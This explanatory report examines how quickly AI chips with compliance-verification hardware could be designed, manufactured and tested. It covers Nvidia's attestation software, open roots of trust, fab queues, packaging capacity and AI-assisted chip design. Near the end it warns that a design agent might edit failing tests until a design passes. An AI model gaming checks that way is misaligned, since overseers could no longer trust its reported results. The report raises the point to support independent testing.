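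Fleet Intelligence itself seems to have needed mostly ordinary software: an agent, a cloud service, and attestation tools that Nvidia had developed for confidential computing. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported that it became generally available in May 2026. That was five months after the announcement and a year after the bill. Work must have started before December 2025, so development took longer than five months, but a large chip firm still responded to political pressure within about a year.

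The pressure probably mattered more than the engineering. In March 2026, three months after Nvidia announced its tool, its industry association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review, adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The demand was also fairly modest, because the draft law would accept facility inspections or company statements instead of timed signals, and it was aimed at smugglers rather than national laboratories.

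On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence software for cloud firms outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. By then the software covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, a small part of an installed base of millions. It can monitor the health of Hopper chips, but its attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. When Nvidia first announced the software, it was still looking at options for Hopper and the older Ampere generation. So even a feature that needs no new silicon can miss many of the chips already in use.

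Firmware could do more than report a location. Petrie and Aarne suggest an operating licence that the owner could renew only after auditors had received signed records showing that the chip's use complied with the agreement. The chip has room for such code. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small programmable processors on each GPU, and the one that manages the chip has access to everything in it, including the memory controllers.

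An owner could refuse to install the new firmware. If inspectors knew about the chip, they would see the refusal, because attestation shows which version is running. Once the owner had installed the update, rollback protection would prevent a return to the old version. A hidden chip could keep running the old firmware without inspectors noticing.

### How long an open root of trust takes

This means everyone has to trust Nvidia. To build a root of trust open to both sides, a crash program could start from OpenTitan, the first open-source design of its kind, whose development dates are public.

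The OpenTitan project dates its work from 2018. In February 2025, Google announced in *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* that a factory had started making production chips, which it expected in Chromebooks later that year and in data centers shortly afterwards. The first Chromebooks with the chips had arrived by March 2026, when Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) described seven years of work with the open-source community. The data-center version was then due later that year, according to *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks* by lowRISC, the organisation that looks after the project.

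The whole effort took at least seven years, including about one year from the start of production to a laptop going on sale. The chip is small, and cheap compared with an AI accelerator. Nuvoton, an established maker of security chips, manufactured it.

Part of the time was spent on attacks by Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security research institute, which tested both engineering samples and production chips before they went into servers and laptops. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes a search for vulnerabilities and ways to harden the chip. According to the institute's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*, some of the resulting improvements will benefit later tape-outs. This is normal for security hardware, but it means a wary government probably should not rely on a program's first chip.

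Seven years is still too pessimistic a forecast for a crash program. The OpenTitan partners had to work out how to design a commercial chip in the open while designing the chip itself, and they had no emergency. A new program could download the finished design. The version in Chromebooks is a separate chip beside the main processor, but OpenTitan's designers have also worked on a version called Darjeeling that fits inside a larger chip. The chip company Rivos announced a tape-out of Darjeeling in October 2025.

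Caliptra shows how reuse can help, because it includes blocks that engineers developed for OpenTitan. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in October 2022 as a shared root of trust to go inside data-center chips, and the first full version of the design followed in 2024. Around two years is much better than seven, but the 2024 release was design code. Each company still has to fit the code into its own chip, check that the two work together and send the result to a factory.

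Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 2 to 4 person-years of engineering work to analyse the processors already on AI chips and find out whether verification code could safely run on them. They estimate that designing a new security block would take 10 to 40 person-years.

These numbers are small for a company of Nvidia's size. Twenty engineers would finish 40 person-years of work in two years, but 480 engineers wouldn't finish it in a month, because much of the work has to happen in order. Nobody can test a block before someone has designed it, or lay it out before the design has stopped changing. New staff would also need teaching from the people doing the most urgent work. Person-year figures also leave out waiting time, such as OpenTitan's year between the start of production and the first laptops, which would have been hard to shorten by hiring more designers.

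The smaller task, analysing the existing processors, is easier to divide. Four engineers could do it in six months to a year, and teams could study chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google at the same time. The time they needed would depend on what the companies showed them. Outside researchers who studied Nvidia's confidential computing had to observe the system at work and infer the rest from patents, talks and other public documents. Nvidia could save a government team most of that effort by giving it access to internal files.

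### What is still missing

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Nvidia's confidential computing is designed to resist "basic physical attacks", such as tapping the connections between CPU and GPU, but not sophisticated ones. That scope suits cloud customers, who mostly worry about other customers and dishonest staff, but it does not account for a state that attacks chips it owns. Researchers have already published physical attacks that defeat trusted execution environments on widely used server hardware.

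Better physical protection exists for smaller devices. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four products, all from IBM or Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken these devices, though it is unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a state. Their makers reveal little about how the protection works. That secrecy may help against ordinary thieves, but a rival government would want to examine those details.

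Nvidia's attestation has the same problem, because Nvidia installs the key, signs the firmware and creates the reference values. Someone who distrusts Nvidia's online service can check a report locally, but Nvidia's own tool still has settings for fetching the reference values and checking for revoked certificates on Nvidia's servers. Using another firm's verifier doesn't avoid the problem either. Intel's *GPU attestation* describes a service that itself checks the CPU's evidence but sends the GPU's evidence to Nvidia. The Decoder reported that China's cybersecurity agency has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. Nvidia denied having any, but its denial included nothing that Chinese inspectors could check for themselves. Publishing the agent's source code doesn't help much when the firmware underneath it is closed.

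Petrie and Aarne offer several ways around this for a separate guarantee processor, the auditable chip that would monitor the AI chip. Its designers could publish the design, and inspectors could compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. The designers could also use reprogrammable chips, whose regular structure makes a hidden change easier to find. A third option is to buy processors from three manufacturers, such as one American, one Chinese and one European, run the same instructions on all of them and accept the majority result. A backdoor in any one processor could not change that result on its own. All of these options add hardware, and none would make Nvidia's existing firmware more open.

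Even a perfectly trustworthy attestation would leave out most of the information needed to verify compliance with an agreement. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the entries in an attestation result, which cover such things as the random number the verifier sent and whether the driver and firmware match their reference records. A pass means that a genuine GPU is running approved low-level software, but that GPU could still be training a model far above an agreed limit.

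Two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, are trying to extend the record to the training itself. In EQTY's scheme, keys in the CPU and GPU sign a list of the software present at the start, and another key signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can then check how the developer trained a model. Petrie and Aarne point out that nothing forces the developer to use the scheme for every job. The scheme can show that one model was made within the rules, but it can't rule out a second model trained with the protection switched off.

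Inspectors need to account for all of a chip's working time, but Nvidia designed its full confidential mode to hide a customer's work from outsiders. Ansari's cheapest way of metering computation uses the performance counters already on the chip, which Nvidia switches off in this mode because someone could use them to infer what a customer is doing. New firmware might let only the chip's security processor read the counters and release a daily total. Engineers would then have to show that the total was correct and revealed no trade secrets.

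Large training runs make the accounting harder. Nvidia says attestation is typically a single check at startup, and on Blackwell one protected virtual machine can include at most eight GPUs. A hundred-day run on 2,900 chips would involve more than 360 of these eight-GPU groups, and inspectors would need to know that the list of groups was complete and that they all belonged to the same run. Rack-sized protection will reduce the number of groups. But the description of an Nvidia talk at the CC Summit (2026), a conference on confidential computing, still lists the task of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as a single system among the challenges.

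The most promising place to collect the missing evidence may be outside the GPU. Chips in a large training run exchange data, and much of the traffic between servers passes through network cards that data centers can replace. Amazon already fits its own cards in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. Petrie and Aarne think a modified card could observe this traffic and read the GPU's memory, and that an outside team might be able to build one without Nvidia's help. Such a card could work with chips that are already installed, but the program would still have to protect it from the data center's owners.

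## What is the shortest time from finished design to packaged chips?

With top priority at every stage, a small batch of a leading AI chip could probably go from finished design (tape-out) to packaged chips in about twelve weeks. At ordinary priority, this takes about five to six months. Most of the difference is time that wafers would otherwise spend in queues. Any verification feature that needs new silicon has to go through a chip factory, whether it is built into an AI chip or into a separate guarantee processor.

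### Why a wafer takes months

*Battling Fab Cycle Times*, a 2017 Semiconductor Engineering article, puts the number of steps for an advanced processor at 600 to 1,000 or more. Most of them repeat, because each masked layer needs its own round of coating, exposure, etching and measurement. After each round, the wafer has to queue again for many of the same machines.

Raw process time is how long the machines spend working on a batch of wafers. Cycle time is the calendar time from start to finish, so it also includes queueing, holds and travel around the factory. The X-factor is cycle time divided by raw process time. One contributor to jms_embedded's thread *Durations of process steps* on the industry forum SemiWiki says the normal range is 2.5 to 3.5. At an X-factor of 3, a wafer spends two thirds of its time in the factory waiting or travelling.

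Some of this waiting occurs because wafers usually travel in lots of 25, and none can leave a machine until it has finished them all. An exposure of one minute per wafer can therefore hold up the lot for 45 minutes. The rest comes from keeping expensive machines busy. If jobs of random length arrive at random times at a single machine, the average job takes 1/(1 − *u*) times as long as the work itself, where *u* is the share of time the machine is busy. That factor is 2 for a machine busy half the time and 10 for one busy 90% of the time. Real factories do better because they have several machines of each type and schedule them carefully, but waiting still rises steeply as they approach full use, as an article on the engineering site EmbeddedRelated explains.

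The industry compares factories by days per mask layer. Robert Leachman, an industrial engineer at Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that factories average 1 to 1.5 days a layer and the best manage 0.8. The article expected 80 to 85 layers for the 7-nanometre generation and perhaps 100 for the 5-nanometre generation, unless factories adopted extreme ultraviolet light. They have since adopted it, and it can print in one pass some patterns that used to need several. Foundries keep their current figures private, so the 80 layers used here are illustrative. They would take 96 days at 1.2 days a layer and 120 days at 1.5.

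Published schedules suggest that 96 days is a little fast for an ordinary order. Europractice's *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2025) lists dates for customers who share wafers to save money. Chips made with the 7-nanometre process were due to ship on August 6, 2026, 121 days after TSMC received the designs on April 7. If the first masks took ten of those days, the wafers took about 1.3 to 1.4 days a layer. In 2021, the Semiconductor Industry Association, quoted by EmbeddedRelated, gave 14 to 20 weeks for advanced wafers.

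### Moving to the front of the queue

A hot lot is a batch of wafers that the factory moves to the front of every queue. There are even faster classes, such as "super hot" lots. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors' *Factory Integration* (2007), a planning document that chip firms wrote together, set targets for each class through 2022. The time per layer was to fall from 1.5 days to 1.05 for ordinary lots, from 0.55 to 0.39 for hot lots, and from 0.32 to 0.3 for super hot lots.

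The factory keeps machines free for a super hot lot before it arrives. The lot has only about five wafers, so each wafer spends less time waiting for the others. The factory also measures fewer wafers, which saves time but makes it easier to miss a manufacturing fault. That is a poor trade-off for a security chip that inspectors will later compare with its published design.

A crash program should plan on more than the 24 days that 80 layers would take at 0.3 days a layer, because that rate was a target and layers have since become more complicated. One finely patterned layer can now need 60 operations. In the SemiWiki thread, a customer with a 5-nanometre chip describes paying TSMC $2.5 million for its fastest service to save ten days. The wafers still took "two months or so" to get through the line. At an illustrative 0.7 days a layer, 80 layers would take 56 days, which fits this account.

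A program might beat 56 days in a factory that put its chips ahead of all other work, but there is no public record of anyone doing so with a leading-edge chip. jms_embedded estimates that machines work on each layer for 5 to 16 hours, or 17 to 53 days over 80 layers, which is too wide a range to settle how much further the time could fall. Dividing the ordinary 96 days by an X-factor of 3 gives 32 days with no waiting.

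Machines also break down, and priority doesn't help a wafer that is inside one at the time. Technicians can often strip and recoat a wafer after a failure during exposure, but according to a contributor to *Durations of process steps*, a failure during etching usually ruins it. A crash program should therefore start several lots a few days apart. This costs more but makes one broken machine much less likely to set the program back by two months.

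### Why a factory can't rush everything

Little's law, a result from the study of queues, explains why priority works only for a few lots:

work in progress = output rate × cycle time

Global Semi Research expects TSMC's capacity for 3-nanometre wafers in Taiwan to exceed 200,000 a month by the end of 2026. If the lines run at 200,000 a month and each wafer takes 96 days, or 3.2 months, they hold about 640,000 unfinished wafers at any moment.

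As long as a factory's output and number of unfinished wafers stay the same, so does its average cycle time. Speeding up some lots therefore slows down others. Suppose the average is 96 days and the factory rushes 5% of its wafers through in 56 days. The other 95% then take about 98 days, a delay their owners might hardly notice. If it rushes half of its wafers, the other half take 136 days. It can't rush them all, because the average has to stay at 96 days.

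TSMC could lower the average time by starting fewer wafers. An average of 56 days at the same output would mean holding only about 373,000 unfinished wafers. But the wafers waiting at each machine keep it supplied when something goes wrong earlier in the line. With fewer waiting, expensive machines would sometimes stand idle and output would fall.

Even a few rushed lots can reduce output if the factory leaves machines empty for them. The customer who paid $2.5 million says this is why TSMC charges so much and offers very few such slots each month. Another contributor to the thread thinks the harm is usually small and the price is high partly to discourage requests. The price hardly matters for a government, since the customer says the fee added less than 20% to the cost of the masks and less than 5% to the cost of developing the chip.

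The slots are harder to get because AI companies already use them. DIGITIMES reported in May 2023 that Nvidia's orders for super hot runs had helped bring TSMC's 5-nanometre lines to almost full use. By July 2024, Chinese customers were offering a 40% premium for the same service, according to DIGITIMES. More recently, Zuhair's *TSMC’s Chip Demand Is So Gigantic* quoted a JPMorgan analyst as saying that customers would pay up to 100% extra for expedited chips. A government without the legal power to demand priority would be bidding against some of the richest companies in the world.

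A few lots would still be enough for engineering samples. If a wafer yields about 50 usable processors, one five-wafer lot provides about 250, enough for engineers to test and for hired attackers to break.

### Masks, packaging and test

The masks have to be ready before the first wafer can start. Semiconductor Engineering cites a survey in which mask makers expected to need about nine and a half days to produce and ship a mask for the 10- and 7-nanometre generations. Writing the pattern takes much of that time. An older machine needed about 30 hours to write a complex mask, while a newer one that uses many beams at once needs about 10. At 10 hours each, 80 masks would occupy one machine for 33 days, but ten machines could write them in just over three days.

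The factory can start once it has the masks for the first few layers, and the mask shop can finish the others while the wafers move through the line. A mask shop that put this order ahead of others might get the early masks ready in about five days, though this is an estimate. It would still have to prepare the data, write each pattern and inspect the result.

When the wafers are finished, technicians test each processor with fine probes and mark the ones that fail. A packaging plant then adds metal contacts, thins the wafer and saws it into separate chips. Europractice allows four days for the contacts and five working days for thinning and sawing. AI chips also need TSMC's CoWoS process, or a similar one, to join the processor and its high-bandwidth memory on a shared base.

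The memory has its own factory line and takes months to make, but the program can order it before the processor is finished. If the new chip uses the same type of memory as the old one, stacks from existing production should fit. With a new type, the program would also depend on the memory supplier's development schedule.

Some of the remaining steps take time even when there is no queue. The resin that fills the gaps under a chip has to cure. In burn-in, technicians run finished chips hot and at raised voltage so that weak ones fail before delivery, and stopping early could let weak chips through. Test times have also grown as packages have become larger, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026).

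The Semiconductor Industry Association says assembly, packaging and test together can take up to six weeks. EmbeddedRelated quotes one manufacturer that could turn stored, finished wafers of simpler chips into products in three weeks or less. Three weeks seems possible for a small, closely watched batch of AI chips if the memory and the base are already on hand, but no source gives a figure for this case.

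| Stage | Ordinary priority | Top priority | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First masks | 10 days | 5 days | Survey of mask makers; the faster figure is an estimate |
| Wafers with 80 layers | 96 to 120 days | 56 days | Illustrative 1.2 to 1.5 and 0.7 days a layer |
| Packaging, memory attachment and test | 42 days | 21 days | Industry association's upper figure; the faster one comes from simpler chips |
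| Total | 148 to 172 days | 82 days | |

If the wafers took 32 days, the theoretical time with no waiting, the total would be 58 days, so even a factory with no other customers would probably need about eight weeks. Making the wafers takes most of the time in every case, and halving the packaging time again would save only ten days. A serious fault in the finished chips would mean a respin, which would take less time if engineers could fix the fault by changing only the metal layers.

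### From a few samples to volume

Large orders can't all be hot lots, so production wafers would have to move at close to ordinary speed. If the program waited for its samples before starting production wafers, the first production chips would arrive 220 to 244 days after tape-out, plus the time engineers spent testing the samples. If it started both at the same time, the first production chips would arrive 148 to 172 days after tape-out. Starting early would save more than two months, but a serious fault in the samples could mean scrapping the whole production run. A crash program would probably accept that risk for some of its wafers.

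Once the line is full, cycle time matters much less. A factory that starts 10,000 wafers a month also finishes about 10,000 a month, whether each one takes two months or four. The capacity the customer can get at each stage limits volume.

In late 2026, every stage is short of capacity. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reports shortages in TSMC's two most advanced processes and in CoWoS, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of the supply. Zheng (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow.

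Packaging may be the tighter limit for large AI chips. TSMC's CoWoS capacity should reach about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). These wafers carry the shared bases, not the processors. TSMC now mass-produces packages of about 4,300 square millimetres, five times the area that a chip-printing machine can expose at once. At most 16 would fit on a 300-millimetre wafer, even with no space wasted at its round edge. A million packages would therefore need at least 62,500 CoWoS wafers, nearly half of TSMC's monthly capacity. If each package held two large processors and each processor wafer yielded 50, a million packages would need 40,000 processor wafers, a fifth of Taiwan's monthly 3-nanometre output.

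The comparison is rough, because phones and other products also use the 3-nanometre lines and many AI packages are smaller, but it shows how quickly larger packages use up capacity. TSMC is already developing packages of 9 and 14 times the exposure area, and at most five of the largest would fit on a wafer. Designers who put a separate security chip in the package should therefore try hard to keep the package the same size.

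Extra spending can't add much packaging capacity quickly. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, gives lead times of at least seven to nine months for packaging machines. A plant that ordered them in January 2027 would receive them between August and October at the earliest. HardverFokusz.hu reports that new plants take three years to reach full production. New wafer factories are also slow to start producing. Zhang (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reports that TSMC's second Arizona factory is due to begin volume production in the third quarter of 2027, and an additional 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan in the first half of 2028.

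Other suppliers could take some of the work. Shortages at TSMC are already pushing orders to outside assembly and testing firms (Chen 2026, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*). Intel sells a rival packaging method called EMIB, but it joins the chips differently, so switching to it late would mean redesigning and retesting the package.

A crash program may not need much new capacity if chips with verification features replace chips that Nvidia would have made anyway. The new version could use the old one's wafer starts, packaging slots and memory orders if it was about the same size and used the same memory. Memory may be the hardest part to change. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Dell expects a severe memory shortage until 2027, so if a design needed an extra stack for each processor, those stacks would have to come from the supply for other AI chips.

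## How far can design and testing be shortened?

Manufacturing and packaging might take only about twelve weeks if a chip has top priority at every step. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), a paper on an AI agent that designs chips, gives 18 to 36 months as the usual time to bring a new leading-edge chip to market. Most of that time goes into designing the chip, checking the design and testing the first samples.

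A well-funded team with good AI tools could probably take a full-size AI chip from first design to tape-out in about nine months. OpenAI and the chip firm Broadcom took that long with Jalapeño, a chip for running trained AI models, according to OpenAI (2026). A crash program should still expect to manufacture its chip at least twice, and some of the hardest security tests can't start until the first samples arrive.

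### Checking a design before manufacture

Simulation is very slow because a computer has to work out the signals in a design at every tick of the chip's clock. At 100 ticks a second, for example, simulating one second of a 1 GHz chip's operation would take nearly four months. Teams therefore simulate single blocks, or the whole chip for a very short time.

Emulation, which runs the design on racks of reprogrammable chips, is much faster. Siemens (2026), which sells chip-design software and equipment, announced in April that its system had captured trillions of cycles of Nvidia designs in days. A chip running at 1.5 GHz completes a trillion cycles in about 11 minutes. That is long enough to start real software, so a firmware team could write and debug its attestation code months before it had a chip. Emulation could still miss a fault that appears only after hours of training.

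Neither method can try every input. In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe a circuit for adding two 32-bit numbers, which their agent tested with 918,000 sets of inputs. There are about 18 billion billion possible pairs, so the agent tried roughly one in 20 trillion.

A formal proof can show that a stated property, such as "no command ever copies the secret key out of this block", holds for every input. Some tools only look for violations within a set number of clock cycles, and *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) warns against reporting such a result as a full proof. Even a full proof applies only to a model of the circuit, so the key might still leak through tiny changes in the chip's power use that the model leaves out.

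Once the layout exists, engineers also check that signals arrive on time across the expected range of temperatures and voltages, that the layout matches the circuit, and that the factory can print it. Small edits can undo this work. In Wang's example, a one-line change to a control signal that feeds many parts of a chip can disturb placement and timing over a wide area.

Firms accept all this because they can't patch a circuit after manufacture. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a mask set for TSMC's 2-nanometre process costs over $30 million, and note that estimates often put checking at more than half of total spending on a chip. Checking also took up roughly half of project time in Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey run with the Wilson Research Group.

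A crash program could save some of this time by running thousands of simulations in parallel, along with proofs of separate properties. Investigating the failures is harder to divide, because someone has to find the cause of each one, correct the design and run the affected checks again.

### Most chips need a second try

In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported that their first silicon succeeded, down from 14.4% in 2024. The overwhelming majority went through several manufacturing passes before production. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives a historical rate of about 30%, but the decline since then may be partly due to a change in how the survey recruits participants. That change was made in 2024, so only the two latest figures are directly comparable.

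Custom-chip projects also usually run late. In 2024, 75% were behind schedule, compared with a historical rate of about two thirds, and most were late in 2026 as well.

The 5% success rate comes from a group of 320 people, so it represents about 16 successes. Siemens also sells tools for checking chips, so it has some incentive to make the work look difficult. But even if the true rate were four times as high, four in five projects would still need a respin, so a sensible planner would schedule one.

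In Wang's formula, the expected delivery time is the time for a first pass plus, for each kind of failure, its probability times the delay it causes. Suppose a respin takes five months, with three to manufacture the chip again at top priority and two to find the fault and test the correction. If the chance of needing a respin is 95%, a schedule that allows only for the first pass is nearly five months too short on average, not counting any third pass.

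First chips that need a respin can still be useful. The first version of Jalapeño was already running large language models in OpenAI's laboratory when a second version went into the factory. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports that the second version does about 25% more work for the same power. In a crash program, inspectors could likewise practice on flawed first chips, and hired attackers could try to break them, while engineers prepared the next version.

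Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* offers one explanation for the failures. A product can fail when hardware, firmware, power and security interact under real conditions, even if every block passed its own checks and the software started in emulation. Verification features are particularly vulnerable because they depend on these interactions. A meter that reads counters across the chip, passes the total to a security block and relies on firmware to report it can fail at any of those steps.

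Experience seems to matter too. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* describes an especially marked decline in first-silicon success among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own. A government that assembled a new chip team might have the same trouble. It would probably do better to have an established firm change the AI chip and have any new team design a small, separate security chip.

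### What has to wait for a real chip

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is a recent example of how long the work after tape-out takes. The team finished the design in November 2025 and by late August 2026 had worked with actual silicon for only three months. The chips must therefore have arrived around May, about six months after tape-out, which roughly matches the ordinary manufacturing time. Three months of bring-up were enough to run several large models fast, but OpenAI said in *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that production qualification was still under way. The company planned to deploy its first chips by the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expected most of the production late in 2027.

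The first deployment was due about 13 months after tape-out, and large volumes nearly a year after that. *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* (Shilov) gives 9 to 12 months as the typical time for a complex chip to enter production if it needs no respin. Even if that period starts at tape-out, manufacture takes five to six months of it, which leaves three to seven months for testing and preparation.

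Validation shows whether the design works, but the firm also has to test every chip for manufacturing defects. Firms can sometimes cut some of these production tests. Wang cites a study at the chip firm NXP that proposed dropping 42% to 74% of the tests on some devices. Those figures are shares of the number of tests, not of testing time, so the time saved could be much smaller. Dropping tests also raises the risk of missing defects, which is a bad risk to take with a security chip.

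Extra staff and money can't shorten reliability tests below a certain length. In a common industry test, sample chips run hot for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, to imitate years of use. Raising the temperature further would age the chips faster, but it could also cause failures that would never happen in a data center.

Security testers can begin well before they have a chip. They can read the design, attack the firmware on an emulator, and try to break into a protective enclosure that holds a heater in place of the AI chip. They need real silicon to measure accurately how much information leaks through the chip's power use, to make the chip skip an instruction with a pulse of voltage or laser light, or to probe its wires. These attacks have no standard duration, because nobody knows in advance how long it will take to find a weakness, or whether there is one.

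Certification can add more time. For FIPS 140-3, the current version of the US government's cryptographic standard, an accredited laboratory tests the product, and then a joint US-Canadian government program reviews its report. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme, the maker states which threats the product resists, a licensed laboratory tests that claim, and a national authority issues the certificate. As a rough guide, either process can take from several months to well over a year, including the wait for review.

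| Work | What can start before the chip arrives | What needs the real chip | Rough duration with the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring-up and validation | Writing tests, drivers and firmware; trying them on an emulator | Power, heat, memory links and full-speed operation | About 3 months to strong results on Jalapeño |
| Reliability | Planning tests and building test boards | Running chips under stress | At least 6 weeks for a 1,000-hour test |
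| Security testing | Design review, firmware attacks, attacks on a dummy enclosure | Voltage and laser attacks, probing, power measurements | No fixed length |
| Certification | Preparing documents; early review of design and code | Tests of the final product | Several months to over a year |

With enough samples, the first three rows can run at the same time. Certification mostly has to come last, since a laboratory needs to test the version that will ship, and a respin may mean repeating some of the tests. The US government could move its own program to the front of the FIPS queue, or use the chips before the certificate arrives. China isn't part of the arrangement under which countries recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates, and it has little reason to rely on an American one. For an agreement with China, it would make more sense to skip both certifications and use the time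 for tests that the two governments design together.

### What AI has designed so far

In December 2025, Krishna and colleagues at the startup Verkor gave their agent, Design Conductor, a 219-word description of a simple processor. The processor used RISC-V, an open specification of the commands a processor can execute. The agent wrote the circuit, built tests, compared the results with a reference simulator and corrected its mistakes. After 12 hours it had a complete layout that met timing at 1.48 GHz, with performance similar to that of a low-cost Intel processor from 2011.

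A team would have to redo the layout for a real factory, although Krishna and colleagues call it ready for tape-out, because the agent used ASAP7, a set of design rules that Arizona State University and the chip firm Arm created to imitate a 7-nanometre process. The processor is also tiny. Without its caches, it occupies a square 70 micrometres on a side, so about 166,000 would fit in the 814 square millimetres of an H100.

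By spring 2026, the team had a new version of the agent that was built on models released in April and could handle tasks 80 times larger. In 80 hours, it designed an accelerator with 5,129 arithmetic units for part of the work of running a language model. It started from a published algorithm for compressing the model's working memory. The agent laid out the design for a reprogrammable chip at 125 MHz and tested it in simulation with data from a small language model. As a custom chip on TSMC's older 16-nanometre process, the accelerator would cover an estimated 5.7 square millimetres, or 0.7% of the area of an H100.

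Two of the agent's smaller jobs are closer to what a verification program would need. It designed a fast encryption circuit in about two days. It also added a new function to an existing network switch in about four hours, although the engineers had to give it much more detailed instructions for that job. Adding a meter or a security block to an existing AI chip is a similar task on a far larger design.

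The agent was instructed to leave out all error handling in the accelerator. That would be disastrous in a security chip, because attackers deliberately cause errors to see what the chip does next. The agent's tests also didn't cover leaks through power use, which can reveal an encryption circuit's key even if the circuit always gives the right answer.

Krishna and colleagues found that human review had become the main bottleneck, and they still want experienced architects to direct the agent. They predict that teams using such systems will tape out the most complex designs in 3 to 6 months. That forecast deserves some caution because Verkor makes the system, but the agent's progress between December and April makes it hard to dismiss.

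Jalapeño is better evidence for large chips. Its main processor is about as big as a chip-printing machine can expose at once, and TSMC makes it with a 3-nanometre process. Nine months is one of several measures of how long the project took. A timeline from the Hot Chips conference put the architecture concept in late 2024, about a year before tape-out (ServeTheHome, 2026). Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from when OpenAI began hiring the team, which is the more relevant figure for a government starting without one.

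It is also unclear how much of the speed came from AI. OpenAI says its models helped the team explore designs and shortened the cycles of measuring and checking them. Shan and colleagues report that AI assistance shrank two types of computing block by 8% and 10%. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) quotes an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the models had improved components engineers had already optimized and had taken weeks off the schedule. Tom's Hardware says designing such a chip from scratch usually takes 1.5 to 2 years, and attributes some of the speed to Broadcom reusing its circuits across customers' chips. Saving a few weeks explains only a small part of the gap between the usual design time and OpenAI's. AI might save more time today, because the models available now are much stronger than those available when the team finished the design in November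 2025.

Nvidia's experience is similar. Tom's Hardware reports that AI now does overnight a GPU design task that used to take eight engineers ten months. But Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, calls checking the "long pole" in the schedule, meaning the step that determines how long the whole project takes, and the company still has to emulate its designs. Faster computers help a little. Nvidia found that its new Vera processor ran a leading simulator and a leading proof tool up to 1.5 times as fast on selected jobs, which at best would cut a 12-hour run to 8 hours.

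Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of respondents to the 2026 survey use AI to check designs beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% use it broadly throughout the process. First-silicon success fell as AI use spread. Chips were also getting more complicated, so the drop doesn't show that AI made them worse, but partial adoption clearly hasn't removed the need for respins.

### How much time would faster design save?

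If AI speeds up only some stages, the others limit the gain. Wang divides a custom-chip project into five stages, gives each a share of the total time and an assumed speedup over roughly 2027 to 2031, and adds 3% for extra record-keeping and review. Applied to a project of 24 months, the central case looks like this:

| Stage | Months before | Assumed speedup | Months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and circuit design | 3.6 | 4 times | 0.9 |
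| Checking and debugging | 8.4 | 2 times | 4.2 |
| Integration and physical checks | 4.8 | 1.25 times | 3.8 |
| Manufacture, packaging and production test | 4.8 | 1.03 times | 4.7 |
| Validation and qualification | 2.4 | 1.2 times | 2.0 |
| Extra record-keeping and review | 0 | | 0.7 |
| Total | 24.0 | | 16.3 |

The project becomes 32% shorter, even though its first stage runs four times as fast. If AI made circuit design instant and changed nothing else, the project would still take 20.4 months. If AI made everything before tape-out instant, manufacture and testing would still take 7.2 months.

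Wang presents the shares and speedups as illustrations of the method, not as measurements. More cautious speedups shorten the project by 14%, and more ambitious ones by half. The central case may be too cautious about design. It cuts the three stages before tape-out from 16.8 months to 8.9, almost exactly the time Jalapeño already took with 2025's models and Broadcom's reusable circuits. The central case also assumes that the factory works at nearly its normal pace. If a crash program paid for top priority and got its chips in 82 days, the total would fall to about 14 months. One five-month respin would bring it back to about 19.

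This suggests using some of the time AI saves for more checking. If an extra month of checks lowered the chance of a five-month respin from 95% to 70%, it would save 1.25 months on average, slightly more than the month the checks took. The case for extra checks is stronger for a security chip, because they might also find a flaw that would otherwise remain in the finished product.

More AI checking helps only if the checks are sound. Wang points out that several AI models can misread the specification in the same way, so their agreement may be weak evidence that the design is correct. An agent might also edit a failing test until the design passes. A program should have people other than the designers write the final tests, and keep those tests where the design agent can't change them. In a joint program, each of the two governments could write its own.

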